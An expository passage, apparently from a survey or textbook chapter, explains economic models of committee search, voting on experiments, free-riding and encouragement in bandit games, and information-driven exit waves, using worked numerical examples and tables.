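Albrecht, Anderson and Vroman (2010), in *Search by committee*, study a group whose members must stop searching together, such as a university department that is hiring. In each period the committee sees one candidate, and each member independently draws a private value for that candidate. The search ends if enough members vote to accept. Otherwise the candidate is gone for good and the search continues into the next period, which everyone discounts by a factor δ. Each member votes for any candidate whose value to them is above some threshold.

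The main result is that committee members set a lower threshold than a lone searcher would. The table gives the thresholds for a lone searcher and a committee of two when all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. A member's expected payoff is its threshold divided by δ, so a lower threshold means a lower expected payoff.

| | Lone searcher | One vote is enough | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
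| Threshold, δ = 0.9 | 0.627 | 0.550 | 0.515 |
| Average number of periods, δ = 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Threshold, δ = 0.98 | 0.817 | 0.638 | 0.695 |
| Average number of periods, δ = 0.98 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 10.8 |

When you and a colleague choose a candidate together, your colleague may accept someone you think is poor if one vote is enough, or reject someone you think is excellent if both of you must agree. Either way, continuing the search is worth less to you than if you decided alone, so you accept a weaker candidate now. The search can still take longer when both must agree, because you have to like the same candidate.

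Albrecht and colleagues show that unanimity is the best rule when members are patient enough. Such members lose little by waiting, so a colleague's veto harms them less than a colleague's bad choice. They also find that more varied candidates, which always help a lone searcher, can hurt a committee. With δ = 0.65 and both votes needed, widening the range of values from 1–3 to 0.5–3.5 lowers the threshold from 1.25 to 1.22. This can happen because a committee member may be outvoted on the extra good candidates, while a lone searcher can accept them and turn down the extra bad ones.

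### Voting on an experiment that suits only some members

In the committee model, each candidate's value to a member is independent of the next one's. Strulovici's *Learning While Voting* (2010) considers a group that keeps voting on the same uncertain option while its members learn whether it suits them.

Suppose three companies share a plant and decide by majority vote whether to run a new process. The old process earns each of them 1 per unit of time. The new one earns a company 2 on average if it suits that company's products, and nothing if it doesn't. Whether it suits one company is independent of whether it suits the others. Earnings from the new process come in occasional lump sums, and a company's first one proves that the process suits it. The longer a company waits without one, the less likely it thinks it is that the process suits it.

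If successes arrive at a rate equal to the discount rate, a company deciding alone gives up when its belief falls to 33 per cent. The three companies stop at 42 per cent if none of them has had a success, and at 37 per cent if one has. Once two have succeeded, all three keep the new process forever.

Strulovici attributes the lower willingness to experiment to two risks. In the "loser trap", the process suits two of the companies, and they impose it on the third. In "winner frustration", it suits one company, but the other two vote to go back. A company that decides alone faces neither risk, because it can keep the process if it works and drop it if it doesn't.

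One company's success makes the other two more willing to continue, although it brings them closer to being outvoted. They are experimenting in the hope that the process suits them too, and they would need a majority to keep it, of which the successful company provides one vote.

Even very fast learning doesn't remove the loser trap. Suppose that there are five companies, two of which have already succeeded. The next success decides the vote. For each of the other three, there is a one in three chance that this success will be its own, which raises its earnings from 1 to 2. Otherwise it is left with a process that earns it 2p on average, where p is its belief. The gain and the loss balance when

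1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (2p − 1) = 0,

so these companies stop the trial if p is below 25 per cent, even if an answer would take almost no time. A lone company would always want that answer. In very large groups, a member has so little influence on later votes that learning is worth nothing to it. It then supports the new process only if it expects to earn more from it immediately, which here means a belief above 50 per cent.

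A planner would experiment for longer than the majority does, because it controls later decisions and counts the earnings of companies that have already succeeded. Strulovici shows that a voting rule can achieve the planner's outcome if the number of votes needed to keep the new process rises on a fixed schedule. A few successful companies can then keep a promising trial going early on, but they need more support later.

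The group may even reject a process that is better on average than the old one. This can happen if the process also produces visible failures when it doesn't suit a company. After one company fails, the other two can each block the process, so they feel safe to keep testing. After one succeeds, each of the other two could be outvoted, so they become wary and may stop. The trial is most likely to continue when it has gone badly for the first company. All three may foresee this and vote against starting.

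If the process suits either everyone or no one, these conflicts disappear. Voting then has an advantage over separate decisions, because no company can leave the experimenting to the others.

### When doubters leave instead of voting

Unlike Strulovici's voters, who cannot leave, members in *Experimentation in Endogenous Organizations* (Gieczewski and Kosterina, 2023) come and go freely, and the median member decides whether to continue a risky policy. They start with different beliefs about the policy, which is good either for all of them or for none.

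Suppose a member earns 1.725 under the safe policy, 6 on average under a good risky policy, and 1 outside the organisation. While the risky policy continues, people stay only if they believe it has at least a one in six chance of being good. As bad news accumulates, the doubters leave, taking their votes for stopping with them. If initial beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, the median remaining member always believes the chance is above 2/7. With the success and discount rates in Gieczewski and Kosterina's example, that is enough to continue, so the organisation never stops unless the policy succeeds.

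This reverses Strulovici's result that groups experiment too little. Gieczewski and Kosterina suggest that their finding helps explain the blood-testing company Theranos, where many disillusioned employees and directors left before they could form a majority against its chief executive. The explanation fits the departures, but everyone in the model sees the results, whereas Theranos misled people about its own.

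### How to tell which rule a team has

The choice of model can start with the team's contract, which may state whether a member can withdraw, return, and use what the others discover later. If an absent member can use later discoveries without contributing, Li's model fits better than one in which departure is final, even if the contract calls the absence a withdrawal.

Records of effort help if the contract is unclear. In Cetemen and colleagues' model, effort changes only when somebody leaves, whereas in Li's equilibria it falls as results get worse and recovers when they improve, without any change in membership. A company that has almost stopped may therefore only be pausing, and the best evidence is whether its effort recovers after a partner's next success.

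Votes and exit waves are harder to tell apart, because everyone stops at once in both. One sign of a vote is that a member keeps incurring costs after asking to stop. A change in one member's costs can also help distinguish them. If A's cost falls from 9 to 7 in the team with costs of 9, 6 and 2, an exit wave starts at a gap of 0.64 instead of 0.5. Under a majority vote, the team still stops at 0.75, because B's vote remains decisive.

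If the team votes, the analyst should also check who left before the vote. A large majority for continuing may mean the members are confident, or that members with doubts have already left.

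## Testing one uncertain option when news is continuous and noisy

Free-riding returns when members decide separately how much to test an uncertain option instead of voting on it. Bolton and Harris built the standard model of this case, and Hörner and Skrzypacz credit it as the source of the main ideas and methods in later work.

Suppose several identical companies can each use an old manufacturing process or a new one. The old process earns s per unit of time (in this section, s is a payoff, not a scope). The new one earns h on average if it is good and l if it is bad, where l < s < h. It is either good for all the companies or bad for all of them. Its earnings fluctuate around their average with Brownian noise of size σ, so a company can't tell from one day's earnings whether the process is good.

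Each company divides its time between the two processes and can change the division at any moment. Each sees what the others do and earn, so they all hold the same belief p, the probability that the new process is good. One company's choice affects the others only through the information it produces. All discount future earnings at a rate r.

The examples below use h = 2, l = 0, s = 1, r = 0.5 and σ = 2.

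### How fast the shared belief moves

Let k be the share of time one company spends on the new process, and let K be the sum of these shares across companies. Over a short time Δ, the companies use the new process for a total of τ = KΔ. We can treat their combined earnings from it as a single step up or down of size σ√τ. The probability of a step up is ½ + h√τ/(2σ) if the process is good and ½ + l√τ/(2σ) if it is bad.

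By Bayes' rule, a step up multiplies the odds that the process is good by about 1 + (h − l)√τ/σ. This raises the belief by about p(1 − p)(h − l)√τ/σ, and a step down lowers it by the same amount. The belief does not change on average, since otherwise the companies should already have changed their minds. Its average squared change per unit of time is

K·[p(1 − p)(h − l)/σ]².

The belief therefore moves most when it is near 0.5 and hardly at all when the companies are almost sure. Four companies that use the new process full time learn as much in a month as one company does in four months.

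### What a company gains and pays

Let v(p) be a company's expected payoff, expressed as a steady income. At belief p, the new process earns m(p) = ph + (1 − p)l on average, so using it costs c(p) = s − m(p) in lost income. A company that spends a share k of its time on it earns s − k·c(p) for now. The movements of the belief add half their average squared size times v″, the curvature of v. Together these give

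v = s + K·b(p) − k·c(p),

where

b(p) = p²(1 − p)²(h − l)²v″/(2rσ²)

is the value of the information that one company produces by using the new process full time. It is positive wherever v curves upwards, because a company can use the new process more after good news and drop it after bad news.

In this equation, companies free-ride because each benefits from everyone's effort, K, but pays only for its own, k. A company therefore uses the new process only if b is larger than c, but a planner for N companies would use it whenever N·b is larger than c.

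### The cutoff for a team that acts as one

If all N companies use the new process full time, the value equation becomes v = m(p) + N·b(p). Its solution is

v = m(p) + C(1 − p)^a·p^(1−a), with a = [1 + √(1 + 8rσ²/(N(h − l)²))]/2,

where C is a constant still to be found. The term m(p) is what a company would earn by keeping the new process forever, and the other term is the value of being able to drop it. Cohen and Solan (2014), in *Bandit Problems with Lévy Processes*, show that a lone player's payoff splits in this way for a much wider class of risky options, including some whose payoffs jump.

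Two conditions determine C and the cutoff. At the cutoff, v must equal s and have zero slope. If the slope just above the cutoff were positive, v would have a kink there. In a short time Δ the belief moves by an amount proportional to √Δ, so the possible gain from moving up past the kink would outweigh a cost proportional to Δ. The team should then not stop yet.

The first condition makes the value of being able to drop the process equal to c(p). The second then gives c(p)(a − 1 + p) = (h − l)p(1 − p), which simplifies to

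p = (a − 1)(s − l)/[a(h − s) + (a − 1)(s − l)].

In the example, a lone company stops at a belief of 0.276, and four companies that act as one stop at 0.146. A company that ignored the future would stop at 0.5, where the two processes earn the same on average.

Impatience, noise and team size affect the cutoff only through rσ²/N. Doubling the noise σ raises a lone company's cutoff from 0.276 to 0.379, and a team of four would bring it back to 0.276.

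### Building the equilibrium

Now suppose that each company acts for itself and that all use the same Markov strategy, which here depends only on the belief. Let K₋ be the effort of a company's partners. Its value equation is then

v = s + K₋·b + k(b − c).

If b equals c, the company does not mind how it divides its time, and v equals s + K₋·c. If v is higher than that, the company prefers to use the new process full time, and if v is lower, it prefers to leave the testing to its partners.

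As in Li's game, the companies cannot all switch at one cutoff. Just above it, v would be well below s + (N − 1)c, so each would rather leave the testing to its partners. There must therefore be a range of beliefs at which everyone divides its time. The equilibrium can be built as follows:

1. Where companies divide their time, b has to equal c. This fixes the curvature of v at 2rσ²c(p)/[(h − l)²p²(1 − p)²], which in the example is (1 − 2p)/[p²(1 − p)²].
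2. The range starts at a stopping belief p₀, where v equals s and has a slope of zero. Integrating twice from there gives, in the example, v = 1 + (p − p₀)/[p₀(1 − p₀)] − ln[p/(1 − p)] + ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)].
3. Since v also equals s + (N − 1)k·c, each company's effort is k = (v − s)/[(N − 1)c].
4. At some higher belief p₁, k reaches 1. Above it, everyone works full time, and v has the same form as under the joint plan but with a different constant C.
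5. The two parts of v have to meet at p₁ with the same value and the same slope. Together with k = 1, this determines p₀, p₁ and C.

According to Hörner and Skrzypacz, Bolton and Harris prove that there is only one symmetric equilibrium but give no closed formula for it. With the numbers used here, only the two boundary beliefs and C have to be found by computer. For four companies, p₀ is 0.251 and p₁ is 0.468. The table gives effort as a percentage of one company's time.

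| Belief | Each of four companies | All four together | A lone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 1.2 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.35 | 6 | 24 | 100 |
| 0.40 | 18 | 70 | 100 |
| 0.45 | 56 | 223 | 100 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 400 | 100 |

When their belief is between 0.276 and about 0.42, the four companies together test less than one company would alone. Below 0.276, they still test a little, although a lone company would have given up.

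### Why the team goes on for longer than a lone company

The team has to stop at a lower belief than a lone company would, because a team member can always ignore its partners and do at least as well as it would alone. If the team stopped exactly at the lone company's cutoff, the payoffs of a team member and a lone company would both start from s with a slope of zero. Just above the cutoff, b equals v − s + c in the lone company's value equation, which is more than c, but in the team b equals only c. The team member's payoff would therefore curve upwards less and fall below the lone company's, which is impossible. The team can't stop at a higher belief either, since a lone company already expects more than s there.

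A similar comparison shows that the team stops before the planner would. At the planner's cutoff, b is only c/N. If the equilibrium team kept testing until its belief fell to that cutoff, b would have to equal c there, and each member's payoff would rise above the planner's average. That is impossible, because identical companies cannot all do better than the best joint plan.

The extra testing at beliefs below 0.276 is the encouragement effect. At a belief of 0.26, testing is worthwhile only because a good result would also lead the partners to test more. Bolton and Harris described the effect in the 1993 working paper that became their article.

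In *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, Keller and Rady (2010) identify two conditions for encouragement. A company's test must make its partners more likely to return to the risky option, and what they then do must be valuable to that company. Brownian news meets both conditions because a good week raises everyone's belief a little but leaves enough doubt for further tests to be useful. If a single success proved the risky option good, the company would learn nothing from its partners' later tests.

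The same order of cutoffs holds when payoffs include occasional lump sums as well as Brownian noise. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2019) gives an example with five players in which the planner stops at a belief of 0.27, players in the symmetric equilibrium stop at 0.40 and a lone player stops at 0.45. The paper also shows that players who can reward and punish each other's past behaviour can come as close as they like to the planner's outcome.

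### What happens in larger teams

The next table shows how the example changes with the number of companies. The payoffs are for a starting belief of 0.5, at which a lone company expects 1.17. The last column shows the share of the planner's improvement over 1.17 that the team achieves in equilibrium.

| Companies | Planner stops at | Team stops at | Everyone works full time above | Payoff under the plan | Payoff in equilibrium | Share of the possible gain |
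|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.211 | 0.258 | 0.435 | 1.23 | 1.21 | 69% |
| 4 | 0.146 | 0.251 | 0.468 | 1.29 | 1.23 | 53% |
| 10 | 0.077 | 0.245 | 0.487 | 1.37 | 1.25 | 42% |
| No limit | 0 | 0.241 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.27 | 30% |

Keller and Rady note that both encouragement and free-riding become stronger as the team grows. In this example, free-riding grows much faster. Even an enormous team gives up at a belief of 0.241, whereas a planner with that many companies would hardly ever give up, because a very short trial would reveal the answer.

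Adding companies can also reduce the total amount of testing. At a belief of 0.4, a lone company spends all its time on the new process. Two companies together spend 91 per cent of one company's time on it, four spend 70 per cent and ten 65 per cent. Each company is still better off in a larger team, because it does a smaller share of the testing.

### The game without discounting

In 2000, Bolton and Harris removed discounting from the model. Total income over an endless future is then infinite, so they assumed that each company minimises its total shortfall, the income it loses by not knowing whether the process is good. To keep this total finite, they added a small flow of free information, equal to what one company would produce by spending a share k₀ of its time on the new process. Keller and Rady (2019), in *Undiscounted Bandit Games*, compare this flow to restaurant guides for diners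 and to patents and articles for research teams.

A company that knew the truth would earn f(p) = ph + (1 − p)s on average. The actual company's shortfall per unit of time is therefore f − s + k·c. Without discounting, it does not matter when the shortfall occurs, so the company should minimise its shortfall per unit of information:

(f − s + k·c)/(k₀ + K).

A searcher on a Brownian path follows the same logic when it minimises its cost per unit of distance. The value function has dropped out of the choice. The company should use the new process full time if

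I(p) = (f − s)/c

is larger than k₀ plus its partners' effort, and not at all if I is smaller. In the symmetric equilibrium, each company's effort is (I − k₀)/(N − 1), or the nearest possible value if this is below 0 or above 1.

In the example, I is p/(1 − 2p). If k₀ is 0.2, testing stops at a belief of 0.143 whether there is one company, two or ten. The encouragement effect disappears because a company that doesn't care when information arrives gains nothing by bringing its partners' tests forward. Companies still free-ride, however, since minimising the combined shortfall of four companies would mean testing down to a belief of 0.045. At a belief of 0.3, total effort in equilibrium is 1.1 with two companies, 0.73 with four and 0.61 with ten.

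The size of the noise does not appear in these formulas. More noise increases the time every company needs to collect a given amount of information by the same proportion, so it slows learning without changing what a company does at a given belief. Keller and Rady prove that the same rule holds when payoffs jump and when the risky option has more than two possible qualities. It fails if the option may be good for one company and bad for another, because the companies' results are then no longer perfect substitutes.

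Without discounting, Bolton and Harris could also find all the Markov equilibria, including those in which companies behave differently from each other. Keller and Rady reported in 2010 that some of these give the team a higher total payoff than the symmetric one. Hörner and Skrzypacz wrote in 2016 that nobody knew whether such equilibria exist in the discounted game with Brownian news.

### Why there are no exit waves

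In the symmetric equilibrium of the discounted game, no company ever stops testing completely. Near the stopping belief, each company's effort shrinks with the square of the remaining distance, so the belief moves less and less. With four companies in the example, it takes about two units of time on average to halve the distance, and about as long to halve it again, so the belief never reaches the stopping point. Effort fades in the same way in Li's game on a Brownian path, where players can also return. An outsider would see testing die down, and sometimes pick up again after good results, but would never see anyone leave.

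The two models also differ in what happens when a partner does less. In Cetemen and colleagues' model, one exit can set off others because the distance covered rises with the square of the total scope. In Bolton and Harris's game, information rises only in proportion to total effort. A company that works full time gives up c(p) for each unit of information from its own tests, however many partners it has. If one partner cuts back at a given belief, the others compare their payoffs with a lower level, s + K₋·c, and become more willing to test.

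A partner's permanent departure would still weaken encouragement, because one fewer company would respond to good news. But going from four companies to three would only raise the stopping belief from 0.251 to 0.253. So a departure could end the testing only at beliefs where the companies had almost stopped anyway.

Under the best joint plan, all four companies stop at the same moment, when the belief falls to 0.146. They stop for good because no further news arrives to change their minds. They stop together because identical companies have the same cutoff, and no company's exit causes another's.

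## Testing one uncertain option when news comes in jumps

In Bolton and Harris's game, each day's earnings bring a little news. Other tests bring no news for months and then a great deal at once. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004, an early version of their 2005 article) gives the example of oil companies that can all drill at a new site. The site is either rich or barren, and the first strike by any company proves that it is rich.

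Each company divides its time between an old field, which earns s per unit of time, and the new site. On average, a company that drills full time at a rich site makes λ strikes and earns g per unit of time, where g is more than s. A barren site earns nothing. Everyone sees who drills and who strikes oil, and all companies discount future earnings at rate r. In the examples below, g = 2, s = 1 and r = λ = 1.

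### How the belief falls while nothing happens

Let p be the probability that the site is rich, and K the companies' total drilling effort. Over a short time Δ, a rich site produces a strike with probability KλΔ. If there is none, Bayes' rule gives a new belief of

p(1 − KλΔ)/(1 − pKλΔ),

so the belief falls by about Kλp(1 − p)Δ. The odds that the site is rich, p/(1 − p), fall by the same proportion in every such interval. After a total drilling time of A without a strike, they are e^(−λA) times what they were at the start.

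Suppose N companies act as one and are about to give up. Drilling a moment longer costs each of them s − gp per unit of time in lost income. The chance of a strike is pNλ per unit of time, and a strike would raise each company's income from s to g forever, which is worth (g − s)/r. If there is no strike, they stop as planned. The cost and the gain are equal at a belief of

p = ms/[(m + 1)(g − s) + ms], with m = r/(Nλ).

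The table shows this cutoff and the amount of drilling, A, that a team does before giving up if it starts from a belief of 0.5. If the site is rich, the team abandons it by mistake with probability e^(−λA), the chance that this much drilling produces no strike.

| Companies acting as one | Stop at | Total drilling time without a strike | Chance of abandoning a rich site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | (ln 2)/λ = 0.69 | 50% |
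| 2 | 0.25 | (ln 3)/λ = 1.10 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.167 | (ln 5)/λ = 1.61 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.083 | (ln 11)/λ = 2.40 | 9% |

### Why encouragement disappears

Keller and colleagues prove that when each company decides for itself and all use the same Markov strategy, there is only one equilibrium. In it, drilling ends at the lone company's cutoff, however many companies take part. Four companies that start from a belief of 0.5 therefore drill for at most (ln 2)/λ in total, about 43 per cent of the efficient (ln 5)/λ, and abandon a rich site half the time instead of a fifth of the time.

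There is no encouragement effect, because a strike would bring a company's partners back only when it had nothing left to learn from them.

Above the cutoff, there is again a range of beliefs at which everyone drills part time. A company is then indifferent between the old field and the new site, which in the example means that its expected payoff is

v = 3p − (1 − p)·ln[2p/(1 − p)].

The number of companies does not appear in this formula. At a belief of 0.4, each company expects 1.027 whether it has one partner or nine, barely more than the 1.025 it would expect alone. Under the joint plan for four companies, it would expect 1.155. Extra partners add so little because everyone responds by drilling less. At this belief, a lone company drills full time, while two companies together do 27 per cent as much drilling, four do 18 per cent and ten do 15 per cent.

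### Taking turns

The companies can do better if they divide the work unequally. For two companies, A and B, the obvious division, in which B stops early and A carries on alone down to 0.333, is not an equilibrium.

By the rule from Bolton and Harris's game, a company wants to drill alongside one full-time partner only if its payoff is above s plus the income it gives up by drilling. While A drills alone, B learns as much as A and keeps its income from the old field, so B has the higher payoff. At a belief of 0.436, B expects 1.127, just enough to make it willing to drill alongside A, while A expects only 1.055. At slightly higher beliefs, B therefore drills whatever A does, and A prefers to let B drill alone.

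So the two have to swap roles at least once. In the simplest equilibrium, both drill until the belief falls to 0.458, then B drills alone until 0.436, and then A drills alone until 0.333. In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (2003), the working paper behind the article, Cripps, Keller and Rady explain the swap by what each company expects next. A will have to pay for the last stretch, so it is in no hurry to get there, while B is willing to drill to bring that stretch closer because it will get it for free.

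The next table compares the ways of sharing the work, with payoffs at a starting belief of 0.5.

| Two companies | Both drill full time above | Payoff of the last to drill | Payoff of the other | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same strategy | 0.456 | 1.147 | 1.147 | 1.147 |
| One swap | 0.458 | 1.143 | 1.190 | 1.167 |
| Very frequent swaps | 0.448 | 1.168 | 1.168 | 1.168 |
| Joint plan | 0.25 | 1.192 | 1.192 | 1.192 |

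Even the most unequal way of taking turns gives the companies a higher average payoff than the equilibrium with identical strategies. More frequent swaps raise the average only slightly here, but they spread the gain so that both companies benefit. But at beliefs just above 0.333, the company with the last turn always does worse than it would with identical strategies.

Taking turns helps because it removes one benefit of shirking. Keller and Rady explain in their 2010 paper that when companies use identical strategies, a company that stops drilling slows the fall of the belief, so its partners drill more than they would have at a lower belief. When companies take turns and the one whose turn it is stops, nobody else is drilling, so the belief stays where it is until that company has done its share. Shirking then only delays a partner's turn.

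However, taking turns speeds up the search without increasing the total amount of drilling. Whoever drills last has no reason to go beyond the lone company's cutoff, so the total is still (ln 2)/λ. If the pair finds nothing, it reaches that cutoff after 0.61 units of time with one swap, whereas under the joint plan it would do 58 per cent more drilling in 0.55 units.

Keller and colleagues also construct equilibria in which no company has a last turn. The companies swap roles after smaller and smaller drops in the belief, infinitely often in a finite time. Each drills a little more because this leads to its partners' next turns. The team can then go on almost to the planner's cutoff, though only one company drills at a time near the end. This result depends on swapping infinitely fast. Keller and Rady (2015) note in *Breakdowns* that such equilibria are not the limit of equilibria in games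 where players move at intervals, so the 43 per cent is the better guide for companies that review their budgets every month.

### When one success is not conclusive

Suppose that a poor site also produces strikes, but only a fifth as often as a rich one, so that it earns 0.4 on average instead of nothing. A strike then makes the odds that the site is rich five times as high, which raises a belief of 0.25, for example, to 0.625. Between strikes, the belief still falls, but more slowly than before, because a period without strikes is weaker evidence that the site is poor.

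Keller and Rady prove that encouragement returns in every Markov equilibrium with a finite number of switches. Everyone would stop at the lone company's cutoff only if a strike there were worth no more to a team member than to a lone company. But an inconclusive strike leaves more to learn, and a team member has partners who help to learn it. The strike is therefore worth more to the team member, so it should keep drilling.

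The effect is small in this example. A lone company stops at a belief of 0.263, four companies with the same strategy stop at 0.260, and the planner would stop at 0.155. Even if its partners were certain to follow the joint plan after a strike, a company drilling alone would give up at 0.256. The effect is also small with the numbers Keller and Rady use in their illustrations, where a good option succeeds three times as often as a bad one. A pair then stops at 0.159 instead of 0.162. So the model with conclusive successes is a good approximation in both cases, although it rules out encouragement.

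Whether successes are conclusive matters more when the companies take turns. With identical strategies, effort again fades so quickly that the belief never reaches the stopping point. If the companies take turns, one of them drills full time until the end, and drilling stops at a lower belief. Keller and Rady show that with enough swaps, every company, including the one with the last turn, is better off than with identical strategies at every belief where anyone drills. With conclusive successes, that would take infinitely many swaps.

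The team could also reward the last company to drill by letting it do less of the work after a success. Keller and Rady calculate six such equilibria for two players. The reward keeps the last player experimenting down to a slightly lower belief, but it also makes the pair drop from two experimenters to one sooner. In the two most unequal equilibria, the other player does worse at some beliefs than if both used the same strategy. Based on this trade-off, they conjecture that no single equilibrium is best at every belief.

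In some of these equilibria, a player who is experimenting alone becomes better off as the belief falls, because the benefit of its partner's turn getting closer outweighs its worsening prospects.

### When the news is bad

In some tests, people watch for failures. Keller and Rady mention aircraft makers that tried to replace nickel–cadmium batteries with lighter lithium-ion ones. After lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium for its A350.

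Suppose the old battery costs a company 1 per unit of time. The new one costs nothing if it is good. If it is bad and the company uses it full time, it breaks down once per unit of time on average, and each breakdown costs 2. A good battery never breaks down, so a single breakdown proves that the new one is bad. As with the oil site, the new option is better than the old one by 1 if it is good and worse by 1 if it is bad.

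Let G be the advantage of a good option and L the loss from a bad one, both per unit of time. A team that acts as one uses the new battery until something goes wrong. If the battery is good, each company gains G forever, which is worth G/r. If it is bad, each loses L until the first breakdown, which costs L/(r + Nλ) on average after discounting. The team should therefore start if the odds that the battery is good are above

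(L/G)·r/(r + Nλ).

The cutoff for the oil site has the same form, with G = g − s and L = s. A lone company's cutoff is therefore again 0.333 and the planner's cutoff for four companies is 0.167, so any difference between the two equilibria comes from the type of news.

With good news, a team's belief in the new option falls until a success arrives, and the team stops testing if the belief reaches its cutoff. With bad news, each week without any raises the belief further above the cutoff, so the cutoff only determines whether the team starts testing. The table shows the share of its time each of four companies spends on the new option if all use the same strategy.

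| Belief that the option is good | One success settles it | One breakdown settles it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0% | 7% |
| 0.35 | 0.2% | 21% |
| 0.40 | 5% | 45% |
| 0.45 | 26% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 100% |

If the companies testing batteries begin with a belief of 0.5, they do what the planner wants. All four use the new battery until it breaks down, and if it is good they use it forever. If they begin with a belief of 0.3, they test too slowly at first and then speed up as their confidence grows. They never start testing if the belief is below 0.262, although the planner would start at any belief above 0.167.

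Encouragement is clearly stronger here, since a lone company would not start below 0.333. It persists even though one breakdown removes all doubt, because a company hopes to show its partners a week without a breakdown, which is only weak evidence that the battery is good. Such a week brings the partners in while their tests are still useful.

The method for finding the cutoff changes too. With good news, a company's payoff has a slope of zero at the belief where it stops, but with bad news it has a kink there. A company at its cutoff gains nothing from seeing a breakdown, because it would have stopped anyway. The whole benefit of testing comes from the slow rise in the belief, so the payoff must start to improve as soon as the belief passes the cutoff.

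Two companies can again take turns. In the example, testing then starts at any belief above 0.263, compared with 0.284 under identical strategies and 0.25 under the planner. Above 0.4, both companies test full time in either case. Just below 0.4, identical strategies do better because both companies already test almost full time, whereas under turn-taking one of them would still be waiting. The slow testing under identical strategies at lower beliefs has no effect here, because without a breakdown the belief only rises.

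Letting the partner test when prospects are worst is also no longer an advantage. In the most unequal equilibrium, A tests alone from a belief of 0.263 to 0.301, and B then tests alone until 0.4. B gains nothing from A's early work, since success only brings B to the point where it must do the next stretch of testing itself. A benefits from that stretch without having to test. At the oil site, by contrast, the company that drilled at the lowest beliefs went last, so it had no later drilling by its partner to benefit from.

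Keller and Rady find that companies that use the same strategy may turn down free information. When their beliefs lead them to test part time, a small piece of public news would leave them worse off on average because of how their partners would respond.

If good batteries also fail occasionally, companies that are confident enough continue after a breakdown. The encouragement effect remains, and there is still only one equilibrium in which all companies use the same strategy. Turn-taking equilibria are harder to construct, because a breakdown can return the companies to beliefs at which they have different roles.

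A conclusive breakdown makes all the companies stop at the same moment. Each is responding to the same news and would stop even if its partners stayed, though an outsider could mistake this for an exit wave. The table compares the models using the examples' cutoffs for four companies with identical strategies.

| News | Encouragement | Amount of testing | Form of equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous and noisy (Bolton and Harris) | Yes, with identical strategies | Stops at 0.251 (lone company 0.276, planner 0.146) | One with identical strategies, in which effort fades |
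| One success settles it (Keller and colleagues) | None, unless players swap infinitely often | Stops at 0.333 (lone company 0.333, planner 0.167); 43% of the efficient amount from a belief of 0.5 | One with identical strategies, in which effort fades; many with turns, which have higher average payoffs |
| Successes are not conclusive (Keller and Rady, 2010) | Yes, but weak in the examples | Stops at 0.260 (lone company 0.263, planner 0.155) | One with identical strategies, in which effort fades; turns can make everyone better off |
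| One breakdown settles it (Keller and Rady, 2015) | Yes | Starts above 0.262 (lone company 0.333, planner 0.167); efficient from a belief of 0.5 | One with identical strategies, in which effort grows until a breakdown; turns are better at some beliefs and worse at others |
| Breakdowns are not conclusive (Keller and Rady, 2015) | Yes | Cutoff between the lone company's and the planner's | One with identical strategies; turns are possible but harder to construct |

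## When a departure reveals what the leaver knew

When companies share all their results, they may leave together because each departure makes the search more expensive for those who stay, or because they all react to the same news. If they keep their results private, each company can see who else is still working but not what they have found. A departure then suggests that the leaver's results were discouraging, which can lead others to leave too.

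Suppose three companies have each run one private trial of the same drug. Each initially gives the drug a 50 per cent chance of working, and leaves if its estimate falls below 40 per cent. A trial gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time, so a good result raises a company's estimate to 70 per cent. If a partner then leaves, the company learns that the partner's result was bad, and its estimate falls back to 50 per cent. If the other partner also leaves because of a bad result, the estimate falls to 30 per cent and the company leaves too, although its own result was good and its costs have not changed. All three leave if at least two of the trials went badly, which happens 22 per cent of the time if the drug works and 78 per cent if it doesn't.

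A company also has to count the partners who stay. In a team of four with two bad results, each of the two remaining companies sees that the other has stayed and infers that the results are evenly split. Their belief is therefore 0.5, and they carry on.

This example ignores the value of waiting. If A has a bad result and expects B and C to act on theirs at once, it can wait a day to see what they do. There is a 21 per cent chance that both stay, which would raise A's belief from 0.3 to 0.7. But if every company with a bad result waits, the companies learn nothing from each other.

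### How quiet spells and waves alternate

In *Learning and Information Aggregation in an Exit Game* (2010, published in 2011), Murto and Välimäki work out how companies resolve this problem. Each company pays c per unit of time to keep testing. If the drug suits a company, the company has successes at rate λ, each worth v. Otherwise it never has any, so a company that has had one success knows that the drug suits it and stays forever. Companies see who leaves but not each other's successes, and leaving is final. The companies share neither costs nor revenue, so a departure affects the others only through what it reveals.

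In the simplest case, the drug suits either all the companies or none. A company on its own then faces the same problem as the lone oil company earlier. With λ = c = 1, v = 2 and a discount rate of 1, it gives up when its belief falls to 1/3. If it starts from 0.5 and has no success, this takes 0.69 units of time.

In a group, nobody leaves before then. After that, the unsuccessful companies can't all leave at once, because this would reveal so much that each would rather wait a moment and watch. They can't all stay either, since they would then learn nothing from each other. Murto and Välimäki prove that there is only one equilibrium in which all companies use the same strategy. In it, each unsuccessful company leaves at random, with the probability that makes it indifferent between leaving and staying.

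Most of the time nothing happens. A company's own lack of success lowers its belief, but seeing that nobody has left raises it by the same amount, so the belief stays at 1/3.

When a company leaves, the others' beliefs drop. In a large group at time 0.69, they fall from 0.33 to 0.2. Each remaining company without a success is then much more likely to leave than before. If any of them leaves, another round follows. A round without departures is good news, so it brings the belief back to 0.33, however many companies have left, and the wave ends. If every round has a departure, the wave continues until all the companies without a success have left, which Murto and Välimäki call a collapse. The rounds follow each other so quickly that a wave takes almost no time.

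Their formulas for large groups imply that a wave of departures spreads like an infection. At time 0.69, each departure leads to an average of 1.39 more if the drug is bad and 0.69 more if it is good. The wave therefore always dies out if the drug is good, but has an even chance of growing until everyone has left if the drug is bad.

| Time | New waves per unit of time, bad drug | New waves per unit of time, good drug | Chance that a wave ends in collapse, bad drug | Average departures in a wave, good drug |
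|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 50% | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.58 | 63% | 2.4 |
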